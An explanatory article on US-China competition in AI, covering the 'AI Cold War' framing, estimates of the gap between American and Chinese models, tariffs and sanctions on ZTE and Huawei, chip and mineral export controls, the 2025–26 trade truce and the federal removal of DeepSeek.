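# The AI race in a new Cold War: economic rivalry, dual-use commercial AI and strategic stability

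## What is meant by an AI race in a new Cold War?

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) and to use it in their economies and armed forces. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba build most of these systems and sell them on open markets, and armies can use many of them. Politicians and journalists call this competition the "AI race". Many of them describe it as part of a "new Cold War", a contested name for US-China rivalry since about 2017 that likens it to the conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1947 to 1991. These terms affect policy, because a government that believes it is in an arms race will accept dangers that it would not accept in a trade contest.

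### Race, arms race and stability

An AI race is a competition between states, and between companies, to build and deploy more capable AI first. An arms race is narrower, with rivals building up their military power in response to each other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It found that scholars tend not to classify the competition over AI as an arms race, mainly because AI, unlike a warhead, has uses throughout the economy. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made an early version of this argument. It compared AI with electricity and the combustion engine, and predicted many separate arms races in particular military uses of AI instead of a single one between two powers. An arms race can therefore be part of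 the wider technology race, and most scholars in Hatz's review who discuss this possibility accept that it might be.

Economic and military competition in AI are hard to separate because AI is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software for the bank to repair can also find it for an intruder. Nuclear technology is also dual use, but a power station and a bomb are different objects, while the same AI model can serve both purposes.

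Dual use worsens what international relations theorists call the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe, so both arm. Suppose a government funds large data centres to strengthen its economy and cyber defences. Its rival sees that the same computing power could also run cyberattacks, and builds its own data centres. Both states are then more threatened than before, although neither meant to threaten the other.

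Strategic stability is the condition in which no rival gains by striking first in a crisis (crisis stability) or by building up arms (arms-race stability). Missile submarines that would survive a surprise attack provide crisis stability, since the victim could still hit back. For the sake of arms-race stability, Washington and Moscow agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences, because a shield on one side would have pushed the other to build more missiles to get through it. There is no agreed version of either idea for AI. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI until they share some notion of what stability would mean for it.

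### Where the "AI cold war" came from

The phrase "AI Cold War" goes back to an October 2018 article in *Wired*, "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All", by the journalist Nicholas Thompson and the political scientist Ian Bremmer. A year earlier, China had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Thompson and Bremmer wrote that by the summer of 2018 American media were full of talk about a new arms race. They meant the phrase as a warning and argued for cooperation with China, but it caught on mostly as a description.

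He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, traced that history and reviewed 62 academic publications that appeared by 2024, along with policy documents from government agencies, congressional commissions and think tanks. They distinguish talk of an "AI race" or "AI competition", which need not concern security, from talk of a cold war, which presents the other state as a threat grave enough to justify exceptional measures. Cold war language also draws on military imagery and the memory of the Soviet conflict.

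Writers who accept the label give several reasons. Since AI is dual use, a rival's commercial progress may become military progress. AI spreads through everyday products and across borders more easily than missiles do, and its future uses are still unclear. The American and Chinese governments are both spending on military AI. In its 2023 adoption strategy, the Pentagon seeks lasting battlefield superiority, while China's People's Liberation Army is preparing for what its planners call "intelligentized" warfare. Some authors add that AI will help determine whether democracies or authoritarian states shape the world order. Others point to economic weapons already in use, such as American export controls on advanced chips.

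Critics of the label fall roughly into three camps, the first of which holds that it exaggerates what China can do. Bryson and Malikova found that in 2020 the stock-market value of American AI firms was about six and a half times that of Chinese ones. Another author counted 61 notable machine-learning models from the United States against 15 from China. Americans have overestimated a rival before. In the 1950s, inflated estimates of Soviet strength led to fears of a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", neither of which existed. That history is a fair reason for caution, but the figures are out of date because they predate January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that performed on a par with some leading American systems.

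Another group of critics argues that fear of China helps technology firms resist regulation, and helps both those firms and defence contractors win public money. Their usual example is the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose chairman, Eric Schmidt, had run Google. These interests explain why the label has vocal supporters, but they do not show that the supporters are wrong, and some of the critics think the fear is partly sincere.

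The remaining critics worry about damage to cooperation. American and Chinese researchers work together less, and many Chinese-American scientists told researchers that they had thought of leaving the United States after the "China Initiative", a law-enforcement programme that critics accuse of racial profiling. Governments find it harder to agree on rules for AI, including military AI. Worst of all, the two states' rhetoric may bring about the confrontation it describes. Zeng, whom He and Heeks also discuss, argues that China's central government too presents AI as a matter of national security, partly in response to Washington, to mobilise local officials, companies and intellectuals.

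The review describes the positions in this argument, but it doesn't show how many scholars hold each one. He and Heeks searched for the English phrase "AI cold war", which finds people who thought the phrase worth using or attacking, and they chose the policy documents by judgement because there were too many to search systematically.

Beijing rejects the term "new Cold War". Chinese officials have called talk of one an "attack and smear" campaign by some political forces in the United States, and they accuse Washington of a "cold war mentality" when it restricts Chinese firms' access to technology, supply chains and investment. This objection is also part of China's case against those restrictions. He and Heeks suspect that Beijing has helped to popularize the phrase by repeating it.

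### How well the comparison fits

The Cold War comparison fits trade worst. The United States and the Soviet Union sold each other little apart from grain and raw materials, whereas American and Chinese companies are each other's suppliers, customers and licensees, in AI and in many other industries. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in stressing these ties, reported in November that Qualcomm and Huawei had announced a multi-year agreement in October to share patents in 5G, computing and AI. It also reported that Amazon's cloud service had begun to offer GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Microsoft offered DeepSeek's R1 to its customers, according to the same article, even though the US Department of Homeland Security had ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems.

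Another difference is that companies and their investors pay for the AI race, whereas governments paid for the atomic bomb, the moon landing and most American research during the space race. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as summarised in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), puts private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the United States, 23 times the $12.4 billion in China. These figures leave out public money, on which China relies more heavily, so the real difference in spending is probably smaller. Neither government could end this race just by cutting its own budget, as Washington ended the Apollo programme.

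The comparison with the Cold War is stronger on ideology. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues that US and Chinese aims for the world order are "fundamentally at odds" and that the technology race expresses this political conflict. If so, the parallel with 1947 extends beyond weapons. But the Soviet Union rejected private industry and the world market and offered its own system as a replacement, whereas China's AI companies compete in a crowded market. Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, reports more than 1,100 language models in China and a price war among their makers, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The two governments disagree sharply about political freedom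 and about who should set international rules, but much less about whether companies should make money from AI.

Two loose blocs are forming. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group for cooperation on technology and AI, and in July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The American group has 24 members and the Chinese one 37, and only Kazakhstan belongs to both. Members do not promise to defend one another, which limits the resemblance to the blocs of the 1950s. Several American allies also keep their distance from American policy. Japan and South Korea have been reluctant to fully back coercive sanctions on Chinese firms, as He and Heeks note, and an adviser to the South Korean president promotes home-grown "sovereign AI" as a model for countries wary of both powers. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations has agreed to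 cooperate on AI with both Washington and Beijing.

Nuclear arms are the one feature of the Cold War that has carried over, although China's arsenal is a fraction of what the Soviet one became. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, such as training a model. They are less sure what would happen if one side expected the other to gain a decisive advantage. Such fears are harder to check than they were in the Cold War, because satellites could count bombers and missile silos but nobody can count AI capability that way.

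### Are both states running the same race?

A race needs a common finish line, and American officials often talk as if AI had one. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Some in Washington and Silicon Valley expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to follow soon afterwards and give its first owner lasting dominance.

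China's latest five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, stresses the application of AI across industry. It also speaks of "commanding heights", so China's leaders do care who leads, but they largely want to lead in using AI. This suits China's strengths. It installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to Stanford's index as reported by The Next Web, and its AI models are cheap. In September 2026 DeepSeek charged $3.96 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output from its V4 Pro model, while Anthropic charged $20 for the same amount from Claude Opus 5.5, according to Global Times.

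Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, go further and conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and no clear evidence in China's public statements or conduct that it is trying to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of the AI race, as saying that people associated with the United States created and spread nearly all of the narrative of a race to superintelligence. They also doubt that Washington is racing consistently, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

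This evidence has limits. Rendall and colleagues make claims only about what China does "in public", and a secret programme would be designed to leave little public trace. Dodge and Hochberg read China's calls for international rules as the tactics of a country that is behind. They argue that Beijing would sign limits, ignore them at home and catch up while others obeyed. A country with fewer advanced chips than its rival also has good reason to concentrate on applications, whatever it would prefer, so its conduct today reveals little about what it would do with equal resources. In the military field, Chinese officials do use the language of rivalry. He and Heeks quote military lawmakers and experts who call AI-enabled combat capability "a focal point in major power competition".

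Still, those who assert that there is a race bear the burden of proof, and the public record supports a narrower claim than they usually make. China is competing hard to spread AI through its economy and army, but the evidence that it is racing to build superintelligence is thin. This matters because a state that wants to lead in applications can tolerate a rival's lead at the frontier, while a state that expects the winner to take everything cannot. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could itself persuade Beijing to join one, which would be another example of the security dilemma.

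### How far apart are the models?

Published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models range from almost nothing to nine months, in large part because researchers measure it differently. Some estimate how long ago an American model could do what the best Chinese model does now, while others compare current scores.

Epoch AI, a research institute, takes the first approach with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. In data to about December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. This second figure compares open-weight and closed models, not countries, but people often quote it as a figure about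 China because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

Two government bodies have measured how far Chinese models trail the frontier, and they reported opposite trends. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning. It placed the model about eight months behind the American leaders, level with GPT-5 and worse than DeepSeek had reported, though nearly equal to the best in mathematics. It also found that the gap was widening. As The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out, the centre may have a political agenda, and the independent Intelligence Index of the firm Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap at the time. Britain's AI Security Institute, which measured only cyber tasks, estimated in July 2026 that Chinese open-weight models were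 four to seven months behind the leading closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presented this as a finding about Chinese AI in general.

Comparisons of scores make the gap look far smaller. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. That figure comes from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A percentage of an Arena rating is hard to interpret, but if the top rating is around 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and the leader would win roughly 56 votes in 100. That is a small margin in everyday conversation, and it shows little about the hardest tasks, where voters may not be able to judge the answers. In October Bloomberg Intelligence also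 found a gap of only 3% on the benchmark LiveBench, down from 9% in May, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scoring 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. Mint also reports that only three of the 15 ranked models were Chinese.

By late November the gap had widened. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index, which pools a wide range of tests, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of the gap reflects a recent change in the index's method that counted somewhat against Chinese models. The same article cites an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The nine-month gap in its headline is a projection, which assumes that tighter American rules on renting out chips in Asia and new defences against distillation (training a model on a stronger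 model's output) will slow Chinese developers further. Several leading Chinese companies deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

The broad indices deserve more weight than the votes, and they put Chinese models half a year behind, give or take a few months, with no steady trend in the gap through 2026. All of these figures cover only released models, and what companies on either side run internally is not visible.

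Better figures might not change many minds. Zilan Qian of the AI policy research centre GovAI asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough for the United States to slow down, and got no clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that observers mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities, so China seems to be "catching up" in any year, whatever the tests show.

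## How did economic rivalry turn AI into a security contest?

American alarm about Chinese AI began with the Chinese government's plans, years before there were Chinese chatbots to compare with American ones. In 2015 Beijing published Made in China 2025, a programme to bring ten industries, including robotics, aircraft and semiconductors, up to the world's best. Planners wanted Chinese firms to supply 70% of the country's core components and basic materials by 2025. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set similar targets for AI in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, when its core AI industry was to be worth more than a trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time).

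Most of the plan is ordinary industrial policy. But it also describes AI as a new focus of international competition, links it to national security and calls for civilian and military researchers to share their results. An American official had some reason to read it as both an economic and a military programme.

### Technology transfer and the tariffs of 2018

American companies had to form a joint venture with a local firm to operate in many Chinese industries. They had long complained that their partners, or the officials who approved the venture, expected them to hand over technology in return. In August 2017 the Trump administration opened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States retaliate against unfair trade practices. In March 2018 the investigators accused China of forcing technology transfers, imposing unfair licensing terms, directing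 state money into buying American technology firms and stealing trade secrets by hacking.

Chinese officials replied that no Chinese law required technology transfer and that foreign firms had signed their contracts freely. This was a weak answer to companies that said the officials deciding on their permits had pressured them informally. Such pressure is hard to prove, and few companies wanted to testify in public against a government that licensed them.

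In July 2018 the United States put a 25% tariff on $34 billion of Chinese goods, many from industries that Made in China 2025 favoured. China answered with equal tariffs, and by the end of 2019 most trade between the two countries carried extra duties. But tariffs did not suit the grievance well, because they raise the price of Chinese goods in America without keeping American technology out of China.

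Export controls are legal limits on selling goods, technologies or services abroad. The United States had run its controls on emergency powers for most of the time since 2001, when the underlying statute lapsed. In August 2018 Congress passed a permanent replacement, the Export Control Reform Act, in which it declared that national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. Trump had made the same point in December 2017, when he said that "economic security is national security". On this view a commercial lead is a security interest, and a rival's commercial progress can count as a threat. The act also required the Commerce Department, which administers the controls, to identify "emerging" technologies that needed protection. The department's list of candidates that November included AI.

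### ZTE and Huawei

By then a ban on American supplies had already halted the main business of ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. The company had admitted illegally shipping American equipment to Iran. In April 2018 the Commerce Department concluded that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible, and it banned American firms from supplying the company for seven years. ZTE could not operate without American chips, and in May it announced the halt. Trump then intervened, writing that the case was "reflective of the larger trade deal" under negotiation with China. In July the department lifted the ban in return for a $1 billion fine and a change of management.

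In May 2019 the department turned to Huawei, a much larger company, and put it on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The department cited an indictment accusing Huawei of breaking sanctions on Iran, while other officials warned that Beijing could spy through the company's network equipment. A week later Trump said a trade deal might include Huawei.

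The ban did not cover Huawei's best chips because they did not come from the United States. Huawei bought them from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. In 2020 Washington claimed authority over chips that foreign companies made for Huawei with American technology or machinery, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. The United States could not have cut off this supply with a tariff.

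### How a network becomes a weapon

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that this kind of power arises because many global networks are lopsided and stay that way. They were arguing against a liberal view of globalisation, associated with the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, in which trade spreads power among many participants and makes each vulnerable to the others. On that view, coercion hurts the country that tries it, so countries have reason to avoid it.

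The process begins with companies looking for profit. As a network grows, newcomers tend to join through its best-connected members, whose service is cheaper or more useful. Those members also learn fastest, which attracts still more customers. Eventually most business passes through a few hubs, and any user who leaves alone loses touch with the rest. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international payments. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Its founders wanted an efficient service and did not plan to create an instrument of state power.

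A government can use such a hub against a rival if it has legal or physical authority over the hub, as well as laws and agencies capable of giving it orders. It can then collect information on the rival's dealings, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut the rival out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Much of the world's internet traffic passes through the United States, so American intelligence agencies could read it, but the US government had no law allowing it to order internet companies to cut a country off. It could both monitor rivals and exclude them through SWIFT, which is based in Belgium, if the Europeans agreed.

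Governments targeted in this way may withdraw from the network, build a substitute or look for a hub of their own to use in return. Farrell and Newman therefore expect this kind of pressure to lose its effect with use, and to lose it fastest if it drives away American allies, who control many of the other hubs. They cite the ZTE ban, which seems to have led Beijing to reconsider its dependence on foreign chip makers.

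The theory does not cover all trade. Oil, for example, has too many sellers for any one state to cut off a buyer. Farrell and Newman tested their argument only on financial messaging and the internet, and described the test as a check of plausibility. The supply of advanced chips fits the theory at least as well as those two cases.

### The case of advanced chips

Each generation of chips costs more to develop than the last, and manufacturers learn from their errors on the previous one, so most competitors have dropped out. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI models, and TSMC makes them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all the fast memory that the chips need. The finest circuits require a machine that prints patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier.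 American and Japanese firms make most of the other equipment.

Washington has direct authority over the American hubs. Its authority extends to many foreign hubs because they depend on American parts and software, such as the light source in ASML's machines, which was developed in San Diego. For the rest, it needs allies, as Farrell and Newman expect where several countries share the hubs. Under American pressure, the Dutch government began withholding ASML's most advanced machine from China in 2019. The Netherlands and Japan restricted more types of equipment in 2023, months after the United States acted alone.

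Export licensing also lets a government monitor buyers, because an exporter applying for a licence must disclose who is buying and why. An American rule of November 2026 extends this by requiring suppliers to collect records showing who owns the customers of foreign data centres. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre's refusal to give this information is a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before proceeding.

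China responded in both ways the theory predicts. It invested heavily in substitutes, including through a state chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made without ASML's best machines. China also had its own chokepoints in minerals.

### What the American rules restricted

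On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to all of China, rather than only to particular suspect companies. The restrictions were based on both a chip's processing power and how fast it exchanges data with other chips, because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. They applied to Nvidia's A100 and the faster H100. The department also restricted equipment for making advanced processors and memory in China, and it required American citizens and residents to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make them.

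The department justified the controls on military grounds, saying that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) used supercomputers to improve the design and testing of nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other arms (Kot, 2025, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*). Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, denied wanting to decouple from China, and Janet Yellen, the treasury secretary, denied wanting to stifle its economic modernisation. Some observers saw the controls as economic warfare. Gregory Allen, a Washington expert on AI policy, wrote that they were meant to "choke off China's access to the future of AI", and another analyst judged their economic cost to be far out of proportion to the military concerns.

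Kot explains the breadth of the rule by what he calls distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Since the 1990s Washington had approved sales of dual-use goods to civilian buyers in China and refused those that would directly and significantly help the army. That policy works only if officials can tell the two apart. Kot argues that this became harder as the Chinese state tightened its hold on private firms and, under its policy of military-civil fusion, drew civilian and military industry together. Because the PLA might end up using a chip sold to an internet company, and inspecting the chip would not reveal this, Washington stopped trying to separate civilian buyers from military ones.

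This account is persuasive about why the old policy failed, but it rests on a single country's case, and Kot warns that this method is biased towards drawing too sharp a contrast between American markets and Chinese state capitalism. It also describes American perceptions, which can be mistaken. An exaggerated fear of losing distinguishability would lead to a broad rule just as a real loss would.

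Later rules mostly closed gaps in the first. Nvidia had made versions of its chips for China, the A800 and H800, that fell below the limit because they exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the department stopped using data-exchange speed as a test and instead used processing power and processing power relative to chip area, which brought both chips under the controls. It also required licences for shipments to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever in the world the chips were sent, so a Chinese firm could no longer simply buy through a foreign subsidiary.

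In December 2024 the US Commerce Department extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Without enough of it, a processor sits idle much of the time, and China could not yet make the best kinds. The same package covered 24 more types of manufacturing equipment and put 140 organisations on the Entity List. The stated purpose was again to keep China from producing chips for advanced weapons and for AI with military uses.

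The last of the Biden administration's measures, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, extended chip controls far beyond China by sorting countries into tiers. The United States and 18 close partners would face few limits, while about 120 countries could each import up to roughly 50,000 H100 chips over three years, with exceptions for approved data centres. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, would get none. Officials wanted to stop smuggling and to keep the largest AI projects in the United States and allied countries. Nvidia objected, and so did governments in the middle tier, which included friendly states such as India, Poland and Israel.

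The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the Biden rule. It said the tiers would have stifled American innovation and insulted dozens of partners. It formally repealed the rule only on 16 November 2026, in a new rule that also set limits on renting chips to Chinese companies through foreign data centres. The new rule requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which American officials consider likely points of diversion. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) treats the new rule as a successor to the Biden rule, and it pursues one of the same aims. However, it has no national caps and depends more on who uses a data centre than on where the data centre is.

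### China's chokepoints

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, gave Beijing the kind of legal machinery that Farrell and Newman consider essential. The law lets China take reciprocal measures against any country that "abuses" export controls to harm Chinese interests. Beijing began to use its powers in July 2023, when it announced licence requirements for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military sensors. The Netherlands had published its restrictions on chip-making machines three days earlier. China announced controls on graphite in October 2023, three days after the second American chip rule. It banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States on 3 December 2024, one day after the third American rule.

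Beijing justified each step on national security grounds, but the timing points to retaliation. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Its position in antimony is much weaker, with a 36% share.

Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for motors, missiles and other products, gave China even more power. In April 2025 Trump announced high tariffs on most of the world, and two days later China required licences for exports of seven rare earths. This time Beijing answered a tariff with a control that it described as a security measure. American duties on some Chinese goods reached 145%, but car factories in several countries began to run short of magnets, and Washington backed down.

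In late September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. China replied on 9 October with controls on five more rare earths and a new kind of rule that would require foreign companies to get a Chinese licence to export products in which certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Officials would review case by case any use in advanced chips or in AI with military potential. The rule copied the American practice of claiming authority over goods that foreigners make abroad. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, and both governments had reason to stop escalating.

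### The truce

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China suspended its October controls for a year and agreed to buy American soybeans, and the following month it also suspended its ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Washington reduced some tariffs and postponed its rule on subsidiaries for a year. The bargain resembles what Keohane and Nye would have expected, since each country could hurt the other badly and both held back, though only after each had used its trade restrictions and learned what the other's could do.

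In September Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, announced that the truce, due to expire on 10 November 2026, would be extended to 10 January 2027. The two governments also agreed to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods, Global Times reported in *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (2026). According to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), Bessent was satisfied with China's soybean purchases but said the country was falling short on other farm products. On 24 November China's commerce ministry kept its ban on the three minerals suspended until 27 January.

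Beijing can still use all of these controls. Exporters of the minerals still need licences, and China's separate ban on supplying the American military has stayed in force, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research institution, points out in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Beijing extended its suspension of the export ban by only two months, so it can bring the ban back at short notice.

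Relations between China and America were visibly strained by the end of November. China's commerce ministry said the American rule on overseas data centres broke understandings between the two presidents, and warned of countermeasures. On 24 November an American jury convicted Huawei of stealing trade secrets. A day later the American government proposed a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, arguing that China and other countries have too much manufacturing capacity, and said it could double the rate. The Chinese government called this a pretext for protectionism and reserved the right to respond.

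Even so, the truce survived the month. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that the tariff fell within what the two sides had agreed, and China's foreign ministry did not threaten retaliation. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group told AFP that Xi wants calm before the Communist Party congress of October 2027 (The Standard, *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs*, 2026). Trump also had reason to avoid a new trade war, because his party had just lost heavily in elections in which voters complained most about the cost of living.

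### The removal of DeepSeek

The order against DeepSeek moved the contest from chips to AI itself. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed it on 24 July 2026, and it took effect that day, though the department did not publish it until 20 October. It bars civilian federal agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they have, along with other companies' tools built on DeepSeek's models. Agencies could ask for exceptions within 60 days. The order does not cover the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies or national security systems, and private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

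Some parts of government had acted long before. The Pentagon's information technology agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, and the Navy, NASA, the Commerce Department and states such as Texas and Virginia also imposed bans, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025.

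The legal basis is a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. The department's main reason is that DeepSeek sends users' questions and the answers to servers in China, where the law gives intelligence agencies wide access to private systems. It also cites serious flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. These are good reasons to keep civil servants off the company's own app and website, but they are weaker for tools that run DeepSeek's open models on American servers, since the data need never reach China. For those tools the department relies more on a risk that other companies' models also carry. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports the department's warning that DeepSeek's models may produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content.

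In a separate warning in September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The complaint about technology lost to China, which the US trade representative had brought in 2018, was now coming from intelligence and police agencies.

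### Security motives and trade motives

The chip rules are the best evidence that security concerns drove trade policy. They cost American companies sales in one of their largest markets, and a government that cared only about its trade balance would have wanted to sell China more chips. The Chinese military was also a real customer, and in 2021 the Commerce Department had already put several Chinese supercomputing centres on the Entity List for supporting the PLA.

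By then, however, security had taken on a broad meaning. Three weeks before the October 2022 rule, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Such a lead holds back China's civilian economy as well as its military. Officials who wanted only to limit China's military could therefore choose the same policy as officials who wanted to wage economic warfare.

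Governments have just as clearly used security arguments to pursue trade aims. In 2018 Trump justified tariffs on steel and aluminium on national security grounds and soon applied them to Canada, a military ally. He was willing to bargain over ZTE and Huawei while his officials were calling them dangers. In 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, tied permission to sell Nvidia's H20 chip in China to a deal over rare-earth magnets, and the US government later allowed sales of the stronger H200 with a share of the revenue going to itself. China has done the same with minerals. In 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States on security grounds, then suspended the ban during a tariff truce, though it is hard to see why a truce would make those exports safe.

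A single measure can also have both economic and security motives. American officials presented the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres as closing a route around existing limits, and it followed reports that the Commerce Department had ignored chip smuggling. But the Treasury, which leads the trade talks with China, wrote the rule with the National Security Council, rather than Commerce, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The administration released it as Trump set off to meet Xi, and he often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

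Bargaining of this kind helped end the escalation of 2025, but it makes later warnings harder to believe. When one government calls a chip or a metal a security risk and then trades it for soybeans or revenue, the other has reason to treat the next warning as a bargaining move.

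## What do limits on AI chip sales cost, and what do they achieve?

American companies can earn billions of dollars by selling AI chips to China, but Chinese developers can use those chips to build AI that competes with America's. The US government has wanted both the income and a lead in AI. Since April 2025 it has banned sales of one Nvidia chip to China, allowed them again in exchange for a share of the revenue, approved sales of a much stronger chip, and then limited what Chinese companies may rent abroad.

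### The case for selling and the case for withholding

Supporters of sales, most prominently Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argue that Chinese customers help pay for new chips, each generation of which costs billions of dollars to develop. If Nvidia has to leave China, those customers will buy from Huawei and other Chinese chip makers instead, which will help those companies catch up. The loss would be hard to reverse because most AI developers, in China as elsewhere, write programs for CUDA, the software that runs calculations on Nvidia's chips. Moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting that code, which few companies will do while they can still buy from Nvidia. An embargo forces them to do it, which leaves them with less reason to return to Nvidia and gives Huawei a tested product to offer other countries.

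Supporters of controls start with compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI and to experiment with better methods. A country with fewer chips can train fewer large models, try fewer ideas and run fewer copies of the models it has. This also limits an army that wants thousands of copies of a model to search for software flaws or sift satellite images. A government also cannot take back chips it has sold. They keep working for years after relations worsen, and the models trained on them last even longer. Supporters add that Beijing intends to replace American chips anyway, so China would use the imported ones while it built its own.

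The two camps disagree mostly about how quickly Chinese factories could make substitutes for American chips and whether Beijing would let its companies rely on American suppliers. The H20 and H200 tested both questions.

### The H20: ban, reversal and a share of the revenue

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the American rule of October 2023 stopped sales of the chips it had been selling there. The US Commerce Department rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), roughly the number of calculations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. The H20 has about a seventh of the TPP of Nvidia's H100, so it is poor at training large models. But its memory is faster than the H100's, and memory speed matters most when a model is answering users, because the chip must reread stored data to produce each new word.

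In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China because, it said, the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth of them that quarter. It wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and orders that it could not use elsewhere. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied Trump, the administration said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. Lawyers and members of Congress objected that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the export control act of 2018 forbids fees for licences.

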